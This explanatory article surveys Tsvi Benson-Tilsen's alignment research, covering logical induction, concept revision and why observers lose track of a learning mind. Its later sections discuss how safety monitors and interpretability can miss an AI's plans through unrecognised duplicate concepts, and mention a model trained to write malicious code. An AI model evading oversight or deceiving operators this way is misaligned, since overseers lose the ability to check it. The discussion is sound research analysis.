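# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on how minds form new concepts, and what that means for AI alignment

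## His methods: mathematical proof, then the revision of concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue goals that people would endorse. He is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and act in essentially every domain that humans can. He worked on logic and decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. He then wrote a long series of essays, on his blog and on the discussion site LessWrong, about how minds form new concepts and what determines their goals. His central claim is that aligning a mind more capable than ours requires a deep understanding of minds, which people do not yet have. He now promotes raising human intelligence through reproductive genetics, so that people might gain that understanding.

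In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their effects. A utility function is a rule that scores possible worlds, and an idealised agent acts to reach the world with the highest score. Benson-Tilsen uses "element" for any part of a mind's structure, such as a concept, a skill, a habit of thought or a goal. In his early work he accepted the idealised agent more or less as it stood and studied what could be proved about it. In his later work he doubts that the idealisation is good enough.

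### Agents that decide by proof

In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) examined a fault in one kind of idealised agent. He was then a research associate at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New report* (2014). UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai devised for cases where outcomes depend on what an agent's algorithm would decide as well as on what the agent physically does. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers an agent a sealed box and a visible thousand dollars. The predictor has put a million dollars in the sealed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone.

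In Vladimir Slepnev's version of the theory, the agent has the complete source code of its universe and of itself. For each available action, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take this action, the payoff is such-and-such", then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The problem is that an if-then statement in formal logic is true whenever its first half is false, so an agent that can prove it will not take an action can also prove that the action would lead to any payoff at all.

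Suppose one action yields 5 and the other yields 10, and the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs. If there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, then there is also a proof that it does not take the 10, and hence a proof that taking the 10 would yield 0. If the agent finds that last proof before the correct one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. So the existence of a proof that it takes the 5 would make it take the 5. Löb's theorem states that whenever arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, arithmetic can prove the statement itself, so the agent does take the 5.

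Vladimir Nesov had already found a fix. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Since the proofs are sound, no such proof can exist, and the bogus payoffs never arise. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". It works, but the agent has to deliberately limit its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep this rule.

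Benson-Tilsen asked whether a milder rule than chicken would work. He gave the agent an oracle that reports whether any given statement is provable, and a fixed order in which to try candidate payoffs for each action. He showed that the agent's choice then depends on only two numbers per action, the true payoff and the first payoff it tries, and that a single pass through the actions is enough to predict that choice. Only one search order guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are, the one that starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. This is another form of chicken, because an agent that could prove it would not take an action would assign that action an unbeatable payoff.

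The result covers a narrow class of agents, and Benson-Tilsen called it only "some small evidence" that self-sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real reasoner does. He gave this as one reason to develop a theory of reasoning for agents that lack this knowledge.

### Logical induction

A person may be unsure how a coin landed because they did not see it, or unsure of the 87,653rd digit of π because they have not worked it out. The doubt about the digit is called logical uncertainty, because the person already has all the information needed to answer the question and only has to reason from it.

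Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" logically implies that it is a 7, as does every other statement, and the laws of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a partial solution that treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market.

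Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for each of various sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents 75 per cent confidence. A slow deductive process also publishes theorems. On day n, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a strategy that uses the price history to decide what to buy and sell each day. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n.

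A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

If a market always priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the proof appeared, each new share would earn 50 cents, so the trader's profit would grow without limit, and it could never lose more than it had spent before the proof. A trader does not need to understand the sentences. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, the trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

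A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, because otherwise some sentences would have no stable price. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders free to switch abruptly would buy it at 49 cents and sell it at 50. With continuous orders, there is always a price in between at which they do neither. This allowed Garrabrant and colleagues to prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Its price for the paradoxical sentence converges on 50 cents.

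The far digits of π illustrate the criterion. Take a list of sentences, each stating that a particular digit of π is a 7. The sentences are easy to write down, but the positions of the digits grow so fast that nobody can compute the nth digit by day n. Assume also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a part of the list in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Suppose the market keeps returning to a price of 6 cents for the newest sentence. A trader buys whenever the price is that low, and limits its risk by never holding more than one share's worth of undecided sentences at a time. Over the long run, a hundred shares cost 6 dollars and about ten of them pay a dollar each, so the trader gains about 4 dollars per hundred shares, indefinitely. A logical inductor cannot be exploited in this way. If the price kept returning to 15 cents,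 a trader could similarly profit by selling. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 10 cents, and each sentence's price moves to 0 or 1 dollar only later, when someone has computed the digit.

Similar arguments prove other properties. A trader could exploit a price that swung up and down forever by buying low and selling high, so every price converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient procedure generates a list of theorems, the market comes to price the nth theorem near a dollar by day n, however long its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs come to sum to a dollar long before anyone can run the program.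 In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed logical inductors for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow.

The guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion does not constrain the price on any given day, and no one can compute in general how long convergence will take. "Logical Induction" calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical" and compares it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which gave statisticians a model to approximate.

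*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one theoretical answer to logical uncertainty, and suggests applying it to a sentence such as "my opponent cooperates". Logical inductors don't make decisions, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) addresses choice directly. Its criterion requires an agent to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and to follow those that correctly predict high rewards. The 2014 problem was how an agent should reason about an action it will not in fact take. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such impossible cases.

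### Why existing concepts fall short

In his essays of the 2020s, Benson-Tilsen instead sees the main obstacle in the concepts people use to think about minds. In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), he argues that these concepts are either confused or too narrow for what alignment requires.

His leading example is corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction. He quotes a description of an agent that shares its programmers' view of it as incomplete, possibly mistaken in its design, and rightly subject to repair from outside. The agent also recognises that its calculation of what the repair would achieve might be wrong. He finds this description compelling and thinks he can roughly imagine such a state of mind, but a utility function captures only part of it. An agent that maximises a fixed score has reason to accept correction when it expects the correction to raise the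 score. The intuitive idea also includes doubt about the score and about the agent's own way of revising it. Benson-Tilsen adds that other formal proposals each capture a different part of the idea, but he doesn't go through them, and a reader who favours one of them will want the missing argument.

Researchers usually respond to a concept of this sort by using it loosely, by substituting a clear formal notion that covers part of it, or by dropping it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that dropping a concept is sometimes right, since nobody needs a theory of anger to build a safe AI. But he doubts that anyone can drop "wanting", because a useful AI will choose actions for their consequences, and something must determine which consequences it steers towards. He expects people who avoid the concept to rebuild it badly under other names. He compares this to Greenspun's tenth rule, a programmers' joke that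 every large enough program in C or Fortran contains a buggy, half-finished copy of the language Lisp.

### The hermeneutic net

Revising a concept is hard because the statements that constrain it contain other concepts. One such statement is that a corrigible agent does not optimise to deceive its operators. Finding a notion of corrigibility that makes this true requires asking what "optimise" means. One answer is that to optimise is to steer the world into a small set of possible states. But if an operator is inspecting the agent's internal workings, the agent could deceive the operator by thinking in a misleading way, so "the world" must include the agent's own thoughts. Working out what corrigibility means now requires working out what a world is. Benson-Tilsen thinks such inquiries usually end in gridlock, or in a local patch that leaves the old concepts in place. Revising one concept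 at a time will not reach a better set of concepts if that set differs from the present one in many places at once and every halfway position is worse than either.

His proposal is to analyse all the relevant concepts together. He calls it a hermeneutic net, after the idea in the study of interpretation that a text and its context each change how a reader understands the other. His list runs to just over a hundred words in fifteen groups, from "agency" and "belief" to "boundary" and "subagent". The analyst works on "action", say, only until it is in good enough order to help with the next inquiry, then moves to "decision", which draws on "action", and so on round the net. For a concept X the procedure goes roughly like this:

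1. Begin with a promising idea about alignment that relies on X.
2. Collect clear examples of X, clear non-examples, near misses, and cases where it is doubtful whether the question even makes sense.
3. Identify the intuitions at the core of X and the formal notions close to it, and find cases that separate them.
4. Ask why people talk about X, and what they may have glimpsed without managing to state it.
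5. Gather the definitions and true statements that involve X, and look for places where they make conflicting demands.
6. Ask whether thought could do without X altogether.
7. Invent candidate replacements, for instance by describing one concrete situation at length and then trying to compress the description.

The last step has a parallel in chess. After reading a paragraph about how pawns defend other pawns and what happens when one is captured, a beginner is ready for the single idea of undermining a pawn chain.

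When a concept changes, the analyst restates the old examples, statements and requirements in the new terms, and checks whether they have become clearer or now create new problems for a related concept. Sometimes it helps to vary two concepts at once and see which pair of variants makes the best sense of a statement that contains both. Benson-Tilsen recommends alternating between this detailed work and reviewing the large confusions, so that the analyst spends effort on the problems that matter.

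The essay's main example is a fictional dialogue about honesty, which shows why the method is needed more than how it works. A character called Ḥaḥam plans to build an honest AI, ask it what its plans would lead to, and reject the bad ones. Rasha, the critic, objects that unless something aims the AI's planning at good outcomes, every plan will be bad, and an AI whose every plan is rejected is safe only because, like a sponge, it does nothing. Ḥaḥam then proposes also asking where the plans come from, and getting honest answers by training a second system, a reporter, to read the AI's beliefs from its internal states. Rasha replies that people can train the reporter only on facts they can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, but the danger lies in ideas that are new to people. Deleting whatever the reporter flags could also lead the AI to develop conceptual Doppelgängers, which are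 other elements that serve the same function without being recognised.

Benson-Tilsen thinks Ḥaḥam forgot what made honesty attractive. The intuition was that an honest mind speaks from the same point of view it plans from, so its report could not leave out anything driving its plans. Using a separate reporter gives that up from the start. Benson-Tilsen grants Ḥaḥam a good answer, that concrete research builds clarity and the large problem can wait until there is more of it. Rasha replies that Ḥaḥam has stopped tracking the original direction and so cannot tell how little progress he is making in it.

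"Logical Induction" supports Ḥaḥam's position. It replaced the vague notion of good reasoning with one exact condition, from which ten further properties followed, and it left the notions of proof and computation unchanged. Benson-Tilsen's case for the net depends on the claim that agency has no surrounding concepts that can be held fixed in this way. The essay's examples make that claim plausible but don't establish it.

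### Difficulties and objections

He calls the method "just the obvious thing to try", says it is unsophisticated and untested, and lists several ways it could fail. New ideas help little without a good way to filter them, because people who share the same mistaken assumptions will generate the same mistaken candidates. Questioning what words mean can turn into a refusal to let any word mean anything. There is no most basic layer of concepts from which to build the others. Many elements make sense only as part of a whole mind, and nobody understands a whole mind. An agent that changes itself may also change whatever an observer has described.

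The difficulty he discusses at most length is that people imagining another mind fill in parts of their own without noticing. Someone who tries to imagine being a bat may picture a cloud of points in three-dimensional space. Bats probably do represent space in three dimensions, but the person has assumed this by using their own spatial imagination, and would not know how to redesign the bat for four dimensions. Similarly, people ask what an alien agent wants but forget to ask in what way it wants things.

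Mateusz Bagiński pointed out that analysing a concept biases the analyst towards keeping it, because the analyst reshapes neighbouring concepts to fit it. Benson-Tilsen built this objection into his procedure by having the analyst ask whether the concept can be discarded. This helps, but an analyst who has spent weeks on a concept is poorly placed to answer that question.

Another reader of *A hermeneutic net for agency* objected to the scale of the project. Many of the listed concepts belong to logic, probability, physics or computer science, and the reader would take those fields "as given", define agency and ethics in terms of them, and test the resulting theories on AI agents in simulated worlds. The reader granted that the established theories may not be final but expected little from reopening them. This approach would greatly shrink the task and add the contact with experiment that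 the net lacks. Benson-Tilsen's own mathematics suggests that it has a limit, because the "if" of formal logic is among the best-established concepts, yet it led the agent of 2014 to take 5 instead of 10. A concept can work well in its home field and still fail in a theory of agents. A sensible compromise would be to start from the established notions and reopen one only when it fails in such a theory.

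Nobody appears to have carried the method through to a worked net covering the hundred or so concepts, though LessWrong posts and comments were still linking to the essay in March 2026. Benson-Tilsen's essays on novelty and on goals analyse parts of the list, one group of concepts at a time. The net is still a proposal, so the case for it rests on how well it describes the problem.

### Coining words and staying curious

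*The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis*, one of two companion essays from 2023 on the practice of this kind of thinking, is about making new words on purpose. Benson-Tilsen argues that people whose thinking goes beyond the existing vocabulary keep needing new words, and that they could together develop the skill of coining good ones. In the hermeneutic net, a thinker can coin a word before having its concept, and use it to refer to a way of thinking they are still learning. Benson-Tilsen coined "telopheme" and his other terms for what determines a mind's goals in this way.

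The best argument against coining words is that a new word takes every reader some effort to learn and can make a half-formed idea feel finished. Benson-Tilsen himself warns against concepts that look innocent but hide an unsolved problem, and a term built from Greek roots can hide one as easily as an everyday word can. A new term is worth keeping if people other than its inventor can use it to sort new cases and agree on the results.

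*Please don't throw your mind away* addresses people who take up alignment because they think the danger is urgent. Benson-Tilsen fears they will treat their playful curiosity as a luxury and suppress it, and he holds that play is part of how a mind produces ideas it could not have planned. He makes the same point in his account of the net, where he criticises "just-in-time philosophy", the habit of revising concepts only when a nearby problem requires it. He suspects this works poorly even in ordinary science.

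The obvious objection to research guided by curiosity is that, if AGI is near, a researcher who follows every interesting question may find the right concepts too late. A field with limited money also has to choose between projects before it knows which will succeed. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the conflict between play and coordinated work on an urgent risk. The objection is strongest against undirected play as a plan for a whole field. It is weaker against play as part of each person's week, since a researcher who works only on recognised problems will seldom find out that those problems rest on the wrong concepts.

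## How a mind takes in new concepts, and why observers lose track

The hermeneutic net is a method for people who want better concepts. In other essays, from 2022 to 2024, Benson-Tilsen asks what happens inside any mind, human or artificial, when it gains new understanding, and how much of this an observer can follow. He argues that a mind that learns enough becomes hard to understand, even for people who understood it well at the start.

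### Four kinds of novelty

Benson-Tilsen uses "novelty" to mean understanding that is new to a mind and does not easily translate into what the mind already has. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), he classifies novelty by how it connects to the rest of the mind and gives parallel cases from language and programming.

| Kind | Relation to the existing mind | In a language | In programming |
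|---|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | Fits in alongside existing elements in the way they already fit together | A new word | Adding a function |
| Diasystemic | Consists of many shifts across existing elements that add up to something coherent | A change in grammar | Rewriting a whole program in a different style that reveals its underlying structure |
| Parasystemic | Forms a subsystem with close internal ties and loose ties to everything else | Scientific jargon | Using a library of ready-made code |
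| Ectosystemic | Stays outside, with at most a narrow connection | Meeting a foreign language | Exchanging data with a separate program |

The kinds overlap, and most new ideas are mainly endosystemic. Symbolic algebra is one of his diasystemic examples. Mathematicians once wrote equations in words, and switching to symbols changed how they did mathematics generally. At the other extreme, a logical inductor consists mostly of loosely integrated novelty, since its traders affect one another only through prices.

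Benson-Tilsen doubts that learning quantum mechanics changes most people's whole way of describing the world, though people who write about AI sometimes cite the move from Newtonian to quantum mechanics as such a change. He thinks most learners keep their everyday intuitions about objects and add Newtonian mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics as separate subsystems, each with its own uses, which makes quantum mechanics parasystemic for them. If he is right, a mind can learn something radical without much change to the rest of its thinking, which would help an observer keep track of it. However, he suspects that very capable minds need diasystemic novelty.

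### Explicitness and possession

A new element usually can't work with the rest of the mind straight away. Benson-Tilsen calls an element explicit to the degree that it is available to be related to other elements when suitable. His main historical example is the axiom of choice, which states that one member can be picked from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no rule determines the picks. Georg Cantor made an infinite sequence of such arbitrary choices in a proof without recognising that no rule could replace them, and later mathematicians relied on similar choices without noticing the assumption. Ernst Zermelo then stated it as an axiom, which let mathematicians work out which theorems depend on it and let some of them object to it.

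Knowledge can also become less explicit. When Benson-Tilsen invented his computer password, he knew it as a string of characters. He then learned to type it without thinking, and now finds it much harder to say aloud than to type.

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes explicitness from possession. A mind possesses an element to the extent that it can do the tasks the element makes possible. For example, he still possesses a password if he can log in with it, even when it has become less explicit and so less available for anything else. Reorganising a program's code without changing what it does makes the code more explicit. Possession barely changes, but programmers can now reuse the program's parts for new tasks. An observer who records only what a mind currently does with an element will therefore be surprised when the element becomes more explicit and the mind finds other uses for it.

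Diasystemic novelty tends to be inexplicit because it is relevant to so much of the mind that making it fully explicit requires a great many connections. It can't use the existing connections, because it doesn't relate to other elements in the established ways. And since it touches many elements at once, the mind can't easily adjust it for one purpose without disturbing others. It can also make older elements less explicit. For example, someone who resolves never to deceive themselves may become unable to finish long tasks, because their motivation had depended on overconfident predictions.

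This limits what an observer can learn by asking, because a mind cannot report how an element influences its thinking if that influence is not available for it to express. Even a mind trying to be completely honest would leave out some of the things that shape it most.

### The voyage of novelty

Benson-Tilsen's argument about AI starts from the premise that people want AGI so that they can understand things they do not yet understand. An AI can provide that understanding only if it first reaches it through a creative search that keeps bringing in new ideas and ways of thinking, which he calls a voyage of novelty. People can manage some of what the AI learns on the way, either because it gives the AI little power, like knowledge of an obscure species of grass, or because people fully understand it, like the concept "coffee cup". But people do not yet understand the things they most want from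 the AI, and he thinks they do not know how to keep those safe.

In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen compares the mind to Neurath's ship, which its sailors must rebuild while at sea. Some of the mind's elements are provisional, or open to revision as it grows. So an observer who correctly understands a provisional element today may be wrong about it later, unless the observer's own understanding grows in a similar way.

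People usually understand one another through what Benson-Tilsen calls gemini modelling. An observer understands an element of another mind by using a twin of that element in their own mind and letting it unfold in a similar mental context. If a friend remembers leaving the stove on, you can guess what they will do next without a theory of worry, because you have the same concepts and similar surrounding beliefs.

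An observer who once understood an element of a mind can lose track of it when its context in the mind diverges from the observer's, even if the element itself stays the same. For example, a piece of code behaves differently if someone changes a function it calls, and an agent with a fixed goal may act very differently after adopting a new decision theory.

Each alien element is hard to understand in itself, and it also makes other elements harder to understand, including familiar ones, because it becomes part of the context in which they operate. The observer may not notice this. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone listening to set theorists without knowing set theory. The listener can tell that they are reasoning but can't check the reasoning. If the theorists invented a powerful general way of thinking, and it first appeared in their set theory, the listener would miss it.

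An observer who knows a lot about how a mind handles some subject can still lose track of its thinking, because the mind may also have conceptual Doppelgängers, which Rasha warned about in the dialogue on honesty. In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022), Benson-Tilsen writes that a Doppelgänger needs to share only some of the original concept's functions. The morning star and the evening star were Doppelgängers until people realised that both were Venus. He also imagines a person with a brain lesion who sincerely says they cannot see a coffee cup, yet reaches straight for its handle. Someone who monitored only what this person could say about the cup would conclude that the person did not know where it was.

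Doppelgängers can also merge into something new. Mathematicians studied permutations of the roots of equations and symmetries of geometric spaces separately before group theory described what the two had in common. Group theory had consequences that would have been hard to see from either subject alone.

Most of these steps describe tendencies, and Benson-Tilsen does not estimate how much novelty would make gemini modelling fail. He also leaves open how an observer might acquire enough of the relevant context without acquiring all of the mind's context. An AI that learned from human writing starts out sharing a good deal of context with people, so the argument is weakest at first and becomes stronger once the AI has developed many ways of thinking that no person has.

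### What an observer can know anyway

An observer can sometimes know something about a mind's effects without following its thinking. A simple program that plays perfect chess searches more positions than anyone could check by hand, but people can still see that it will win any winning position and have no other effect, unless an opponent tries to use it for something else. Garry Kasparov keeps revising his view of a position as he thinks, and a spectator can't predict his moves but can predict that he will beat an ordinary player. If a search has a unique answer that people can verify, as with a computer-checked proof, they can ignore how the answer was found.

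The exception for searches assumes a perfect implementation, in which the search has effects only through its answer. An observer could also predict the overall effects of an agent known to want only one thing, provided the agent's growth did not change what it wanted. But all of these cases require a reliable limit on what the system does. Benson-Tilsen doubts that people can impose such a limit on open-ended science, in which a mind keeps changing how it thinks to describe new phenomena.

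### His doubts about interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of AI systems, mainly the numerical activations inside neural networks. They can record every activation and change any of them. In the dialogue *Koan* (2024), Benson-Tilsen argues that studying this data can be a poor way to understand the system, even though complete access to the data seems to remove much of the observer's difficulty.

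Benson-Tilsen imagines investigators who can see a computer's memory but do not know that it is running a program with a hash table. A hash table uses a formula to turn each item's name into a memory location, so the program can find the item quickly. The pattern in memory depends on the data and on where the computer puts the table, and in some programming languages the formula itself changes from one run to the next. An expert might recognise the hash table anyway, but investigators who had never come across the idea would not know what to look for.

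The investigators might train a model that predicts the next state of the memory perfectly and still not understand hash tables. Benson-Tilsen would expect someone who understood them to be able to build one from scratch, adapt the idea for another purpose, and explain it in a few paragraphs. He suggests the investigators would do better to program a computer for some demanding use, such as running a large business, because they would probably reinvent the hash table along the way. To study minds, he recommends that people deliberately change how they think, observe the results, and look for principles that would also apply to an AGI.

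Dmitry Vaintrob, who agrees with only about half of the dialogue, replies in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* that physics has succeeded by the ordinary method. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists built a theory of atomic orbits that they knew made little sense but roughly matched their measurements. Werner Heisenberg then rearranged some of its numbers into a matrix and found a better theory. Vaintrob argues that rough ideas often lead to the right concepts if people keep testing them, and that researchers can reach the same concepts by many routes. A commenter responds that physics is easier because data are almost unlimited and theories are easy to check. Vaintrob thinks both advantages are even greater in interpretability, though he accepts that its subject is messier.

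His reply is convincing for a network that stays fixed while people study it. It is less convincing for an AI that keeps changing how it thinks, because the laws of physics, unlike such an AI, did not change while physicists studied them. Benson-Tilsen's alternative, studying human thought, has a related weakness, because the principles it reveals may not carry over if an advanced AI's mental context is very unlike a human one. He hopes to find principles general enough to carry over, but has not shown that they exist.

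Doppelgängers make safety monitoring harder. Suppose researchers find an AI's concept of a coffee cup and check whether its plans use that concept. The AI could still make plans involving the cup by treating it as an object with a certain shape and density, without connecting it to coffee. A search for structures that share a lot of information with the known concept might find a crude duplicate, but a Doppelgänger can also be partial, spread across many skills, or reconstructed only when needed.

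### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became better than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. This suggests that minds working on the same problem often develop similar concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that people lacked, and tried to teach people those concepts.

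The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at each step. They then kept only the concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Of the rest, they dropped the 27.1 per cent that patterns from human games described at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

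Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. Three of the grandmasters improved their scores out of 12, from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent.

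In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work, and without it White would have been lost. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster.

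The evidence of learning is suggestive. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they state. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

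If the grandmasters really learned, the study answers one of Benson-Tilsen's doubts. Researchers found useful concepts in a network's activations without knowing in advance what they were looking for, and people acquired them without anyone putting them into words. In his terms, the grandmasters gained twins of AlphaZero's elements, which they could do because they already had an exceptionally rich context for chess. The study doesn't show that people could learn from an AI in a field where they lack such a context, or from an AI that kept changing as they learned. The researchers didn't try to find every concept that affected AlphaZero's play, which a safety monitor would need to do. Benson-Tilsen also treats chess as an exception, because people can bound what a chess program does without understanding its concepts.

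### Unfamiliar concepts in newer models

Work on medical AI extends the AlphaZero result to fields where the right answers are less clear. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. The researchers expected the model to rely on chemical marks on the DNA, but found that it relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone and tested it on a separate group of 25 people. It had a 78 per cent chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 56 to 95 per cent, and the researchers caution that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected. Biologists already used fragment length in cancer research.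 Its use for Alzheimer's was new but fitted easily into what they knew, so for them it was endosystemic.

In *Glyph* (2026), radiology reports were enough to interpret 52.5 per cent of the concepts examined in Merlin, a medical imaging model. Radiologists who looked at the images could make sense of many of the others. So, given the right context, people may be able to learn to recognise a concept even when researchers can't match it to existing descriptions.

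The strongest result of 2026 comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July. Anthropic researchers looked for concepts that a language model is ready to put into words. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction in its activations that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They could then list the words most active at any point. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared on the list, followed by "seven".

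These representations are close to what Benson-Tilsen calls explicit elements, because many parts of the model can use them. They account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but have a disproportionate effect. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice with another. When they changed only the part of the representation that the model could put into words, the replacement became one of its five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they changed the rest. When they suppressed the part it could put into words, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

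This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Benson-Tilsen's argument. If complicated plans have to pass through a small part of the model that people can read, that part is a good place to monitor. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared there.

Another experiment in the same paper supports his worry about Doppelgängers. The researchers gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked it to continue. It used the correct tense, but "past" never appeared among the active words. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. So the model can use information without activating the word an observer would look for. The method also describes concepts only in the model's existing vocabulary, mostly as single tokens, so a concept that people have no word for might appear as several related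 words or not at all.

Finding readable concepts in a model does not establish that the model isn't planning harm in some other way, which a safety monitor needs to establish. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the AlphaZero study as an example of machines teaching people, but describes verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even when anyone can inspect the model's weights.

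## What determines a mind's goals

An observer who could read all of an AI's concepts would still have to find out which of them determine what the AI tries to achieve. In the idealised agent, a utility function determines this. But a utility function scores worlds as the agent describes them, and a mind that gains enough understanding will describe the world differently.

### Ontological crises

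Peter de Blanc gave an early account of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new description of the world but its goal is still defined in the terms of the old one. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it may not know how to score how well a state of the world meets its goal.

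One option is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejected this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

He proposed translating the goal instead. When the old and new models each have a finite number of states, a program can look for a map from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and another map back. If the maps are good, the agent can translate a new state into old terms, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. The program adjusts the maps to reduce the total mismatch as far as it can. The agent then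 gives each new state the average score of the old states it maps to.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the two ends matched the old ends, the second and fourth squares matched the old inner squares, and the middle square matched both old inner squares almost equally. The right end therefore scores 1 and every other square scores 0, as most people would expect.

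This case is easy because the right end looks the same in both models. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give that square a score of 1 and the new middle square about a half. De Blanc's measure of mismatch, rather than the old goal, determines whether standing in the middle is a partial success or a failure, and another measure might give a different answer. He called the method ad hoc and said it was impractical for large models.

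### Value drift or conflict

In an October 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen argued that any mind that gains a lot of new understanding faces a dilemma. If it integrates the understanding, its way of describing the world changes. It then has to restate its values in new terms, which involves free choices like the one about the middle square, and its values shift.

If the mind does not integrate the understanding, something else has to apply it. Most ideas are provisional, so something has to work out what they imply in each new situation, and that takes a mind able to investigate and decide. The rest of the original mind relies on the answers but can't fully check them, because it lacks the understanding. In effect, it has taken in a second agent whose aims may conflict with its own. The same could happen to a person who runs a program to search for a solution to a very hard problem. The more the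 program has to discover for itself, the more likely it is to be able to keep making discoveries, including for other ends.

Benson-Tilsen also suggested a way to avoid the dilemma. A mind could keep its values in the old terms and use the new understanding to find actions, but take an action only if its predicted consequences have a clear meaning in the old terms. An agent in the corridor could then use the five-square model to reach the right end, but would never count the middle square as a success. For many everyday goals, the mind would lose little by this restriction. A person who wants a warm room can use a heater designed by someone with a much deeper understanding of heat, because both know what a warm room is.

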